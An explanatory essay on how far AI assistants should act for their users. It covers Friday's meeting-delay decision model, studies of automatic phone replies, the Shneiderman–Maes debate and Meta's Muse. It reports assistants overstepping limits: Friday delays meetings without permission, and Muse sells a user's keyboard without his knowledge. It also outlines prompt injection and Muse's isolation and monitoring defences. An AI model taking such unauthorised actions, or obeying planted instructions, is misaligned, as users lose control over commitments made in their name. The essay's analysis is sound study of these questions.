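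This formula gives a rule for how long to wait. If r is the chance per minute that a silent user will answer, waiting one more minute gains r(h − a) on average. Friday should take the decision back when another minute's delay would do more harm than that to the people in the room. Suppose the user's decision is worth 12 points more than Friday's. With a user at their computer, r is about 1/5, so Friday should wait another minute if the harm is less than 2.4 points. With a user who has only a Palm, r is about 1/60 and the limit is 0.2 points. Friday should therefore take the decision back sooner from a user who is hard to reach, even if their judgement is just as good.

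If each minute of waiting does the same harm as the one before, the comparison between waiting and acting never changes, and an assistant that was right to start waiting should continue until it gets an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a design for long-running tasks, in which the agent pauses, notifies a person and resumes when they approve. That is reasonable when nobody needs the result soon. For people in a meeting room, a long wait is much worse than a short one, so Scerri and colleagues made the penalty for waiting rise exponentially.

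Delaying the meeting is most useful when the user has a moderate chance of answering. A user who answers quickly will probably do so without the delay, and one who has switched off their phone won't answer within an extra 15 minutes.

### A late attendee and an unanswered question

Chalupsky and colleagues give one plan that their system produced. If the user isn't there five minutes before the meeting, the agent asks the user what to do. If the user still isn't there when the meeting should start, the agent waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

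An invented example shows why such a plan can make sense. Ruth is due to meet four colleagues at 3:00. She isn't there, and she hasn't answered the question that her assistant sent to her phone. Suppose that:

- a decision by Ruth is worth 10 points
- she has a 40% chance of answering in any five-minute period
- keeping her colleagues in the room costs 1 point for the first five minutes, 3 for the next five, 9 for the next, and so on, tripling each time
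- a 15-minute delay costs 3 points, but lets everyone go back to their desks in the meantime.

For a routine meeting, a decision by the assistant is worth 4 points on average. If the firm's director is coming, the average is −10 because a wrong cancellation is so embarrassing.

| What the assistant does from 3:00 | Routine meeting | Meeting with the director |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | 4.0 | −10.0 |
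| Waits up to half an hour for Ruth and never decides | −31.7 | −31.7 |
| Waits five minutes, then decides | 5.4 | −3.0 |
| Waits five minutes, delays the meeting by 15, then decides if she still hasn't answered | 6.4 | 4.6 |

If the assistant waits five minutes and then decides, the value for the routine meeting is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 5.4. If it delays the meeting instead of deciding, Ruth has three more five-minute periods to answer, and the chance that she does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Delaying is then worth 0.784 × 10 + 0.216 × 4 − 3 = 5.7, so waiting five minutes and then delaying if she hasn't answered is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5.7 − 1 = 6.4.

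The five-minute limit looks fine in the routine column but bad in the other. Scerri and colleagues explain their first version's failures in the same way. The limit worked well when Friday's decisions were about as good as the user's, and badly when the user's decisions were ten times better.

By their own estimates, waiting indefinitely carried an even greater penalty. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Friday scored 14.8 if it decided at once, −277 if it waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked before deciding. Adding a delay to the strategy of asking first raised its score only to 42.05, and when the user was away from the department, it lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. No strategy was best in every situation, so Friday had to choose one for each.

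### Choosing a strategy for each meeting

Friday chose its actions using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions whose results are uncertain. The model lists the possible situations, called states, and the actions available in each. It also gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. A computer then works out which action in each state gives the best total on average, including the steps that may follow. The resulting list of actions is called a policy.

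Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the researchers divided time finely. A state included the time, the user's location, any answer from the user and the status of the meeting. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. Because the policy covered every state, Friday could change its action when the situation changed. For example, if the user left the office, an answer became less likely, and waiting might no longer be the best action.

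The model also addressed the earlier failures. It penalized wrong cancellations heavily, so Friday would ask before cancelling. It penalized each further delay of the same meeting more than the last and ruled out a fourth, so Friday would choose one long delay over dozens of short ones.

The researchers then varied the penalties to see when Friday would ask. It asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. If the penalty was low, Friday could safely reschedule alone, and if it was very high, Friday could confidently rule rescheduling out. Raising the value of colleagues' time had a similar effect for a different reason. Once the penalty for waiting was high enough, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because the risk of an unanswered question was too great. It also stopped asking altogether if the expected response time was long enough.

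This may be best for the group, but users can lose control over a decision just because they are driving or in another meeting. They may have strong views about the decision and not know that their assistant is about to make it. Delaying the meeting doesn't fully solve this, because the delay is also a decision the assistant makes for the user and everyone else invited.

Users could set limits that no calculation of penalties would override. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in certain situations, for example when they were in their office at the time of the meeting and knew they would answer. The planning software also avoided any earlier step that might lead to a forbidden one. The researchers combined all ten limits that users had set, which ruled out 1,180 of the model's 2,760 states. No single user was willing or able to supply that many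 limits, so Friday still had to make most choices using the penalties that the researchers had chosen.

The model treated each decision as if it were the only one. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that if an assistant hands its user many decisions at once, the user is less likely to answer any of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) addresses this problem for several agents whose questions compete for one person's attention. Each question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the information elsewhere and withdraws the question. Scerri and colleagues also suggested letting an assistant make a decision that the user could later reverse, but left this for future work.

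### What the group gained and gave up

The new version never repeated any of the four failures. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members almost stopped emailing each other about being late, spent less time waiting in meeting rooms, and no longer had to email the group to find a speaker.

These results are encouraging, especially since the system ran for months in a real office, but the users were the research group that built it. They understood Friday's mistakes better than most people would and had reasons to put up with them. The papers report no comparison with a similar group without assistants, and no count of how many of the 230 automatic changes the users would have made themselves. Scerri and colleagues note that user feedback was too subjective to show whether Friday's decisions were the best possible.

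Privacy was a problem throughout. Friday posted its user's location on a web page, which colleagues often used to find each other. The people being tracked felt they had less privacy, and some worried about the security of the credit card numbers the system used to order lunch.

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* that they had designed the project to study how software agents coordinate with each other. They hadn't anticipated problems with privacy, social norms and deciding when an agent should act alone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused trouble, lists the project as "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

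Some users also changed their own habits, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting. Their colleagues may have welcomed this, but Friday was supposed to adapt to its users' day.

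## Two studies of how people feel when the phone decides

The people who used Friday had also built it. Researchers have since asked people who did not build the software how they feel about a phone that acts for them. In 2003, Anind Dey and Louise Barkhuus asked about applications that people mostly had to imagine using. Almost 20 years later, a group in Pittsburgh installed a working agent on people's phones and let it answer their messages.

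### Three levels of interactivity

Barkhuus and Dey distinguished three ways for a phone to respond to its user's situation. With personalisation, users set in advance what an application should do. With passive context-awareness, the application tells users that their context has changed, and they decide what to do. With active context-awareness, the application detects the change and adjusts its behaviour automatically. For example, Ruth's phone could go quiet in client meetings because she wrote a rule for them, because it notified her that a meeting had started and she silenced it, or because it detected the meeting and silenced itself.

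In the study Dey and Häkkilä describe, the researchers divided the subjects into three groups and gave each group a different level, but all the subjects considered the same set of real and hypothetical applications. Every day, the subjects reported how they would have used each application that day, whether they thought it would be useful, and what reservations they had. The researchers interviewed them at the end. The daily reports tied people's answers to real days, which is better than asking them in general whether they would like a clever phone.

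Subjects felt less in control with either kind of context-awareness than with personalisation, but they preferred the more proactive applications and said they would use them. Dey and Häkkilä suggest that owning a mobile phone already means giving up some control, since anyone can ring at any time, and that people accept this in return for a smoother day.

Surprisingly, the passive versions also reduced the feeling of control, even though they left every decision to the user. This may be because the subjects also feared that service providers would track their location and behaviour, and that several applications would compete for their attention. Even an application that only informs its user has to monitor the user's situation and interrupt them. With the more proactive versions, people also wondered how they would know that an application was acting, what it was doing and why.

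The study provides limited evidence about preferences. Its subjects imagined an application that worked as described, so nobody missed a call from a child's school because the phone had wrongly gone quiet. They could easily picture the benefits but had to guess how the mistakes would feel. Each group also considered only one level, so the preference for proactive applications comes mainly from comparing groups, not from people weighing all three versions. Dey and Häkkilä acknowledge that without long-term studies of real use, it is generally hard to know which features people like and which they merely tolerate.

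In *The Context Gap*, the summary of her doctoral dissertation, Barkhuus draws a more cautious lesson from the experiment. She reports that people found the technology more intrusive the more autonomously it behaved. She attributes this partly to the "context gap", the difference between what sensors can represent about a situation and how people understand it. She thinks no technology can close this gap. She recommends that applications inform users instead of acting for them, and that users describe their own context and define what the application does. This would return the decisions to users, but her experiment suggests that they would still feel less in control than with a plain setting.

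### An agent that explained its user's silence

*Laila is in a Meeting* (Jain, Farzan and Lee, 2022) describes an Android agent that replied to messages when its user seemed unavailable, and gave the sender a reason. A typical reply started with the label "AUTO-RESPONSE" and told the sender that Laila might not be able to respond and that her phone was in a bag or pocket. The agent worked in WhatsApp, Signal, Slack and several other apps. It did not ask permission for each reply, because the researchers wanted to spare busy people from looking at their phones at all.

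The agent first spent a week collecting data on each user. Whenever a contact wrote after at least five minutes without a message, the agent recorded 58 facts about the moment, such as the time since the user last unlocked the phone, the background noise, the ringer setting and any calendar event. It also recorded whether the user attended to the message within 7.2 minutes, a threshold the researchers took from earlier studies. A learning program used these records to build a separate model for each user that predicted when a new message would go unattended, and retrained it every day.

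To choose a reason, the agent used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the things that contributed to it. Suppose that, without any facts about the moment, the model estimates a 40% chance that Ruth will leave a message unattended. A calendar event alone raises this to 60%, a covered phone alone raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 80%. The event adds 20 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, so its value is the average, 25. The covered phone adds 10 or 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the 40-point increase. The event has the larger value, so it is the better reason to give the sender. The agent gave at most three reasons. For the experiment, it drafted up to seven versions of each reply, including one that gave no reason, and picked one at random.

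This method explains the model's prediction, which may have little to do with why the user is not answering. If Ruth often leaves messages unread while she plays music, music is a good predictor, even if she would happily turn it off to talk.

The researchers tried to protect users' privacy by having the agent report what its sensors detected without inferring what the user was doing. It might report a dark, silent environment, but not that the user was asleep. It gave only the category of the last app the user had opened. It replied only to people in the user's address book, and each reply appeared in the same conversation as the original message, so users could see what their contacts had received.

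Jain and colleagues recruited 14 people and kept 12. One had a phone that couldn't run the software, and another withdrew after the briefing because they were uncomfortable sending automatic replies to their contacts, so the results leave out the recruit who objected most strongly. In the second week of the two-week study, the agent sent 310 replies, between 6 and 61 per participant. Participants rated replies in daily questionnaires and gave interviews at the end. The study took place in late 2020, when many people were working or studying at home with their phones close by.

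Most participants found the agent useful. One stopped checking messages at red lights, and another didn't have to worry about birthday greetings coming in during a doctor's appointment. Six had less explaining to do afterwards. The reason the agent gave most often, that the user hadn't used the phone for a while, was also among the most popular. One participant liked it because "it tells you what I'm not doing".

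The average time people took to attend to a new message rose from 18 minutes in the first week to 23 in the second, as the researchers had hoped. But the study had no comparison group, and one participant, whose average rose from 8.5 minutes to 19, was on a ten-hour road trip when the replies began. Only half of the participants reported using their phones less, while the rest reported using them more, some out of curiosity and some to stop the agent from replying.

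### True statements that gave the wrong impression

One participant was asleep in bed when the agent told her father that she was in a noisy environment. The microphone had probably picked up her air conditioner. She thought the message made it sound as if she was at a party, and imagined her father wondering where she was. Some contacts found the replies about dark and silent environments "creepy". Participants strongly disliked sharing even the category of the last app they had used. One was happy to reveal that an app was educational, but thought "entertainment" would make the sender feel ignored.

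These replies illustrate the context gap. The agent's statement about the noise was correct, but it misled the father because he had to guess what the noise meant. The researchers had stopped the agent from guessing what users were doing, so the users' contacts had to guess instead. A reply that she was asleep would have revealed more about her but worried him less.

Unsuitable replies also reduced the freedom the agent was supposed to provide. When it told one participant's mother that the participant was listening to music, the participant immediately messaged her to say they were free to talk. Another answered sooner than they otherwise would have because the agent had revealed that they had just been using a communication app. Others saw a message seconds after the agent had replied to it and had to explain that the reply was a false alarm. These users lost control over what their contacts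 were told and felt obliged to respond at once.

The researchers counted an automatic reply as unnecessary if the user attended to the message within 7.2 minutes. The agent replied on only 3% of those occasions, and it failed to reply on 55% of the occasions when the user did not attend to the message in that time. Yet all 12 participants reported unnecessary replies, and only four mentioned missing ones. As with calls that wrongly go to voicemail, users may never notice a reply that the agent failed to send. The threshold was also too short for some people. One participant thought that answering within 20 to 30 minutes was quick enough. If such a person answered a message after 15 minutes, the study would count an automatic reply sent in the meantime as correct, but the user would find it unnecessary.

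People changed their own behaviour to manage the agent. One participant kept checking for a message from their landlord so that the agent wouldn't answer it, and switched the agent off before going somewhere unusual. The participant with the noisy air conditioner wanted the agent to reply, so she would open a message after about five minutes to see whether it had, and answer it herself if not. The agent counted this as attending to the message and learned that she was available at such times, which made it less likely to reply in future.

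Users could make the agent wait up to seven minutes before replying, and nine of the 12 changed this setting. A longer delay gave them more time to answer first. But one participant's boyfriend complained that when an automatic reply came late, he expected it to be a real answer. The participant shortened the delay for his sake, which left less time to prevent the automatic reply.

Other contacts sent the same message up to three times because they weren't sure it had arrived. Some amused themselves by triggering replies until the user had to stop the app. The researchers didn't interview the contacts, so these accounts come from the users. One participant recalled asking someone for a reference and being told that the person needed more time because a parent had died. The participant wanted to answer such a message personally, and suggested that the agent scan for serious messages. To do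 that, the agent would have to read people's conversations, which the researchers had avoided to protect privacy.

### Control over a phone and control over what others hear

The subjects in the 2003 study worried that an application might act without their knowing. The messaging agent largely solved this problem by showing every reply in the conversation, but its users still felt a loss of control because they couldn't take back what it had written or decide how a parent or landlord would interpret it. Ruth can turn the sound back on if her phone wrongly silences itself, but if an agent gives a client a misleading reason for her silence, the client may not believe her correction.

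People would have found it hard to predict these problems just by imagining the agent in use. Someone who reads that an agent will share the background noise may worry about privacy, but is unlikely to think of an air conditioner. Still, the two studies differ in too many ways to show that real use makes people less willing to give up control. Most of the 12 participants liked the agent despite its mistakes, and the researchers did not test a version that asked before each reply.

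### What people choose when they can set the limit

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), 16 people with jobs ranging from police officer to journalist tried an assistant called SpotMe, then set limits on it. They explored a public website about deaths involving US police while SpotMe tracked their screen, speech, mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds, a language model chose whether to stay silent, ask if the person wanted help, or offer help directly. The researchers had developed these three modes in an earlier study with 14 people, in which a researcher secretly played the assistant.

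Participants first used SpotMe, then looked through a record of its decisions, and finally chose the most it could do.

| Highest level allowed | People who chose it | One participant's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assist (it may help directly, ask or stay silent) | 7 | Answering a question every time would be "tedious and annoying" |
| Ask (it may ask or stay silent) | 4 | Wanted to explore alone a little first |
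| Silence (it waits for a request) | 2 | Wanted to use it like an ordinary chatbot |
| Depends on the situation | 3 | Wanted direct help with unfamiliar topics, but questions when feeling confident |

These choices suggest that no single level would suit everyone, or even the same person all the time. One of the two who chose Silence still wanted SpotMe to tell them if they were completely misreading the data. But the seven choices of Assist don't show that people want assistants to act for them. Those seven kept SpotMe's original setting, and "Assist" meant only that SpotMe displayed advice, which Oh and colleagues would class as suggesting. People can ignore unwanted advice, unlike an unwanted text to a client. The participants also chose after about 90 minutes on the researcher's computer, too short a time to learn whether they would tire of answering SpotMe's questions.

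The study showed more clearly that people treated what SpotMe could observe and what it could do as separate matters. Nine participants let it keep following their screen, speech and input, but four of them limited it to Ask or Silence. One wanted it to keep observing silently so that it would already understand the problem when they asked for help. Designers therefore can't assume that someone who lets an assistant observe this much also wants it to act on what it observes.

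The record also showed when SpotMe had assessed whether to help and decided not to. Before seeing this, some participants had mistaken its silence for a delay. All 16 agreed that the record helped them understand its decisions, with an average rating of 6.44 out of 7, although five disagreed with a decision or part of its explanation. A similar record might have helped the woman who kept opening messages to see whether the agent had answered. One drawback was that five of the 16, after learning what SpotMe observed, changed or expected to change how they clicked or spoke so that it would understand them better.

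If preferences vary this much, an assistant has to learn what each user wants, and early mistakes may drive people away before it does. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the assistant in advance using simulated people. They took 1,000 fictional adult profiles based on US census statistics and had a language model write a week of activities for each. An assistant then proposed actions and the simulated users reacted, which produced about 100,000 examples covering five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much control the user keeps, how the assistant communicates, and how it adapts to different settings. A preference about control might be that the assistant must always ask before spending more than $50. The researchers trained a small model on the examples, then had it adapt, on each user's own device, to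 that user's feedback.

Five human raters checked 600 of the examples, and 67% of their ratings were "usable", 25% "borderline" and 8% "unusable". That may be good enough for training, but the reactions are a language model's predictions of what people want, so they are not evidence of what 1,000 people want. The researchers also chose the five kinds of preference from earlier studies, so the simulation couldn't show whether people care more about something else.

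Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant with 34 real people, using scenarios like those on a phone. Participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can learn people's preferences from a modest amount of feedback. But as in the 2003 study, participants were judging scenarios, so they didn't have to explain a bad decision to their own friends and family.

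## The argument over delegation: Shneiderman, Maes and their successors

The participants who tried SpotMe chose different limits for it, and designers also disagree about which limits are good for people. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the question at conferences in January and March 1997. Shneiderman wanted people to operate their tools themselves, while Maes was building software agents that learned what people liked and acted for them. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts from the debate as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

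### Operating a tool or instructing an agent

In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse each step. In his FilmFinder, about 1,500 films appeared as dots, and the display changed within a tenth of a second as the user dragged a slider for length or year. He argued that such displays help people find things nobody thought to look for. One display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a treatment decision. Some of the dots formed odd lines that looked like a software bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of drug arrests from the same day in one county. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all such patterns.

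Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He thought people take responsibility for their actions when they can predict the results, and that calling software "intelligent" or "autonomous" encourages them to blame the computer. He also pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even if it could have helped. This argument applies even to an agent that rarely makes mistakes, because it is hard for users to answer for an assistant when they can't tell what it will do next.

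Maes replied that people had too much to do. Twenty years earlier, a computer had typically held only what its one user put there. By 1997 it connected its users to a network that changed all the time, and many of them couldn't program a video recorder. When people have more work than they can handle, they delegate, and a better interface doesn't remove the need. Maes said she wouldn't repair her own car engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

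Maes also denied that delegating means giving up all control. In Kasbah, her group's online marketplace, a user could tell an agent to sell a U2 album within two months, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until near the deadline. The user left the haggling to the agent but knew the lowest possible price in advance. Friday's users did not know the worst possible outcome when they let it make "such decisions" alone.

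By the end, the two agreed on a lot. Maes described agents as an addition to good interfaces, and said that users must be able to understand an agent, control it and bypass it. Shneiderman said he might have written her slide on this himself. He accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does to the temperature, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. By that standard, Ruth's phone can switch a call from Wi-Fi to the mobile network without asking, but moving the call to the car's speakers has to be predictable because the driver can hear it.

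Maes also said that people should take responsibility for their agents. She had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent, and during the March debate a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took pictures with it. Most were useless because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for providing too little feedback. This division seems fair, but it means that the user of an agent can't always carry the whole responsibility.

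Maes limited her case to tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Of the five agents she described, only Kasbah could commit its user to a deal. Her arguments therefore give less support to an assistant that texts clients or books cars.

Later researchers have mostly treated delegation as a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent could still ask before it acts. Shneiderman's complaint that agent designers neglect the interface is still relevant. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had users try commercial agents on tasks like those in the agents' marketing, and found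 usability barriers that made it harder to delegate work and oversee it.

### Autonomy and the user's goals

Neither Shneiderman nor Maes defined autonomy in their debate. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in their workshop proposal *User Autonomy*, define it as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Their example is a colleague, "Jim", who welcomed video-conferencing into his office but then found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he taped an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a felt bag for the microphone.

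On this definition, people don't need to control every step. If Ruth only wants to reach her client, she loses nothing when the assistant picks one of two similar cars. But in *User Autonomy*, the workshop report, Friedman (1998) adds that autonomous people also decide how to reach their goals. Ruth might care about the means, for example if she avoids one ride company because of how it treats its drivers. Friedman also recognises that a restriction can increase control overall. Standard interfaces limit what each user can do, but they spare people from learning a new interface for every program.

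The report describes four ways that a system can undermine autonomy, using a framework adapted in part from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1997 paper *Software Agents and User Autonomy*. Each could affect Ruth:

- **Missing capability.** The system can't do what the user needs. Ruth's assistant might have no setting that stops it from texting a particular client.
- **Complexity.** The setting exists, but using it takes more skill, memory or attention than the user has.
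- **Missing knowledge.** The user can't find out how the system works. Friedman's example is a mail filter that deletes messages without showing its rules.
- **Misrepresentation.** The user has false information. The assistant's maker might promise that it asks before contacting anyone, when in fact it replies to messages without asking.

Even if the mail filter works well, its user can't tell whether it is following their principles or has merely happened to agree with them so far. This supports Shneiderman's view that good results aren't enough. But Ruth doesn't know exactly how her accountant reasons either, and nobody thinks she has lost her autonomy by hiring one. She can ask the accountant questions, check the results and go elsewhere. It seems reasonable to expect an assistant to allow the same, but not to give a full account of its inner workings.

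### Visible inferences and decisions about other people

In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards, both at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, considered systems that try to infer what people intend. They imagined someone dictating a document when a colleague asks the building's system to connect them. Whether the system should put the call through may depend on who is calling, whether the document is a resignation letter, and what the person dictating is wearing. A system can detect that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not what she trusts the assistant with. Bellotti and Edwards concluded that people must make such decisions themselves, and can do so only if they know what the system proposes to do.

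Such systems therefore need to be intelligible, which includes showing users the evidence behind each guess. They also need to support accountability, which here means letting people see who is responsible for actions that affect them. Bellotti and Edwards turn these aims into four design principles.

| Principle | What it could mean when Ruth's assistant texts her client |
|---|---|
| Tell users what the system can do and how it understands the situation | Ruth sees that the assistant expects her to be 15 minutes late and can text the client |
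| Give feedback before, during and after an action | She sees the message and number before it goes, and a record afterwards |
| Disclose who is acting and what they are doing | The client can see that software sent the text for Ruth |
| Give users control over actions that affect them, and defer to them, especially where interests conflict | Ruth can stop the text, and the client can refuse automatic messages |

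The original principle concerns users of the system, so letting the client refuse extends it slightly. But the reason for the principle, that people should have a say over actions that affect them, applies to counterparts too.

Bellotti and Edwards observed that Microsoft Word's automatic corrections infuriated people because they were hard to stop or reverse, not simply because Word made them. They recommend that if there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system should act and make correction easy. It should ask for confirmation only if the doubt is significant, and offer choices if it has no real basis for a guess. Like Dey and Häkkilä's advice to automate less under uncertainty, these recommendations don't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

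A language model that reads Ruth's messages can often tell a formal client from a friendly one, so their expectation that systems relying on clever interpretation of simple data would fail is partly out of date. The model still can't learn what nobody has written down, such as that the client confided in Ruth over lunch. And even if it correctly predicts what she would say, that doesn't mean she has authorised it to say it. The client will take the message as evidence of what Ruth chose to do.

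### Giving up small choices to make larger ones

Mark Zuckerberg makes an ambitious recent case for delegation in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He predicts that everyone will have an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" on their relationships, health, career, finances and home, giving them more time for things they enjoy and helping them accomplish more. He thinks agents should share the goals and values of the person they serve, not those of the company that built them. Osmonbekov (2026), reporting on the essay for Fortune, contrasts this domestic vision with other labs' focus on automating work.

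The underlying argument for delegation is that people have limited attention and spend much of it on small choices. If they hand those over, they can give more thought to the choices that shape their lives, and so gain autonomy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that delegating is a way of exercising autonomy. It argues that if people are entitled to use a website, they should generally be able to send an agent instead, since the entitlement remains theirs. But a free decision to delegate doesn't guarantee that the results will serve the person's goals, since someone could freely choose an assistant that then wastes their money.

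The argument for delegation holds only if the assistant knows the user's goal, the choices are small, and the user can notice what the assistant does and take the authority back.

People often work out what they want while dealing with the details. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Ryen White's claim that agents will save users from breaking large tasks into smaller ones. That helps someone who wants a car to a fixed address, but someone planning a holiday may discover while comparing routes that she would rather stay in one place.

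Goals also change. Suppose Ruth has always apologised to a client who disputes her invoices, but has now decided to be firmer. An assistant that learned from her old messages will draft another apology. She can refuse to send it, but she may accept it if she is in a hurry. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final choice over whether to use AI-written text doesn't by itself establish control over the action. The user must also be able to change an earlier direction.

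A choice that takes little time can still matter a lot. Suppose Ruth takes 60 seconds to choose a channel and write a message. If the assistant does it, she spends 10 seconds reading its report. If one message in 50 upsets a client and takes a half-hour conversation to put right, repairs add an average of 36 seconds per message, so delegating takes her 46 seconds and saves 14. If one message in 30 goes wrong, repairs average 60 seconds, and delegating loses her an average of 10 seconds per message, before counting any damage to the relationship.

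People also enjoy making some choices. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions as they bake. That gives them more time together at the oven, but another family might most enjoy arguing about what to make. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's preferences depended partly on how much they valued taking part in an activity themselves. People also judged separately how much of the work an AI should do, how much it should lead, and who should make the important decisions. The paper recommends letting users set these boundaries differently for different tasks, or even for stages of the same task, so a family could choose the cake and leave the shopping to the agent.

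**Noticing and taking back authority.** Friedman's workshop report describes how Macintosh installers added, moved and deleted files automatically. This was convenient until something went wrong. Users didn't know which files had gone where, so they found it extremely hard to undo the installation completely. An agent that works through the night could make its messages and purchases just as hard for its user to trace and undo.

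Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that each person stays in control and decides how much access Muse gets. The National (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that users can disconnect apps and services at any time, and notes that critics have faulted Meta's earlier products for lacking safety, privacy and user control. The ability to disconnect an app is valuable, but it doesn't show Ruth what the assistant will do while the app is connected, and it doesn't undo what the assistant has already done.

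In his essay, Zuckerberg also argues that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, the problem of aligning agents with individuals will have been solved. But people can scrutinise only what they see, and someone could happily use an assistant for years without knowing about the calls it wrongly blocked. Widespread use would be better evidence of alignment if users could inspect what their agents did and easily switch to another.

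Other critics think the danger lies in autonomy itself. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *My Problem with Agents*, argued that autonomy makes programmers lazy, because a program they call autonomous "has the right to be quirky". Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, warned that technology meant to increase people's freedom and control can also limit both. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, but is more favourable to systems that keep some human control. It gives the example of an outsider who hijacks an agent and makes it hand over confidential information. This objection doesn't rule out Zuckerberg's vision, since an assistant can work around the clock within firm limits, but it does count against solving every problem by giving the agent more freedom.

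*Self++* (2026), a framework for people working with AI in virtual and augmented reality, offers a compromise. The user states an outcome and constraints, the AI proposes a plan, and they revise it together until the user approves it. The AI asks for more confirmations when a step is new or the stakes are high. This would meet many of Shneiderman's concerns, but it takes up some of the attention that Maes wanted to save, so it suits planning a holiday better than sending a two-line text.

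### When the channel is part of the message

Choosing between a call and a text seems ideal to delegate. The choice takes seconds, and the assistant's records of how quickly people respond may be better than Ruth's memory. When she is running 15 minutes late, it makes sense to text a client who answers texts within minutes.

But suppose the planning authority has rejected the client's extension, and the assistant, following the same reasoning, sends the news by text. The client reads it on a train and concludes that Ruth didn't want to face an awkward conversation. A call would have let the client ask questions and hear that Ruth was sorry. The assistant informed the client quickly, but Ruth also wanted to keep the client's trust.

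The meaning of a channel depends on what two people normally do and what has happened between them, and an assistant can learn little of this from response times. A rule that serious news always deserves a call wouldn't solve the problem. If Ruth and the client always text, a sudden call might frighten the client before Ruth speaks. Someone else may want to read bad news alone before discussing it. Bellotti and Edwards argue that context-aware systems should support people's control over how they present themselves to others. The choice of channel is part of that presentation, since the client will assume that Ruth made it.

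A text sent in place of a call is also hard to take back. Ruth can call afterward, but the client will already have heard the news by text. If she explains that her assistant chose to text, the client learns that she left the news to software, which may be worse.

Ruth could instead delegate by type of message. The assistant could choose the channel for arrival times and routine confirmations, while she still chose it for apologies, bad news and disputes about money. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people feel more in control when they start the delegation themselves and may resist it when the system does. That is a reason to let Ruth list the message types herself instead of offering her "always allow" after one successful text.

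Any list will have gaps. A message about being late is routine the first time, but may need a personal apology the third time in a month. The assistant could count the delays and hand the decision back to Ruth. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) offers some support for this approach, finding that people felt more in control with an agent that handed over decisions only when it detected a possible privacy risk than with one that required approval at every step. But that feeling can be mistaken, because the selective agent protects its user only from risks it recognises. If it classes the rejected extension as a routine update, it won't ask Ruth what to do.

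## Meta's Muse and the keyboard sale: how far a standing permission reaches

Ruth could tell her assistant which types of message it may handle alone. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, gave a much looser permission when he let Meta's new assistant, Muse, deal with people who wanted to buy his things on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was outside his building to collect a keyboard that Robb didn't know he had sold.

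### How Muse is built

Meta gives every Muse user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in the company's cloud and is separate from other users' machines. Muse works there instead of on the user's phone, so it can continue a long task after the user closes the app. Muse has a browser, file storage, and connectors that link it to accounts such as the user's email, Instagram and Facebook. It can also write its own connectors for other services that allow access by programs.

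An assistant that reads emails and web pages will sometimes read text that an attacker has planted, such as a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements. Engineers call this prompt injection. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta assumed Muse might be under attack at any time and tried to limit the damage. Muse and its tools run in an isolated part of the virtual machine called the runtime cell, which also holds its working files. Even with full administrator rights inside the cell, Muse has no special rights outside it. Meta keeps passwords outside the cell, where Muse can use them to log in but can't read them. Separate safety models check the input and output of Muse's language model for signs of an attack.

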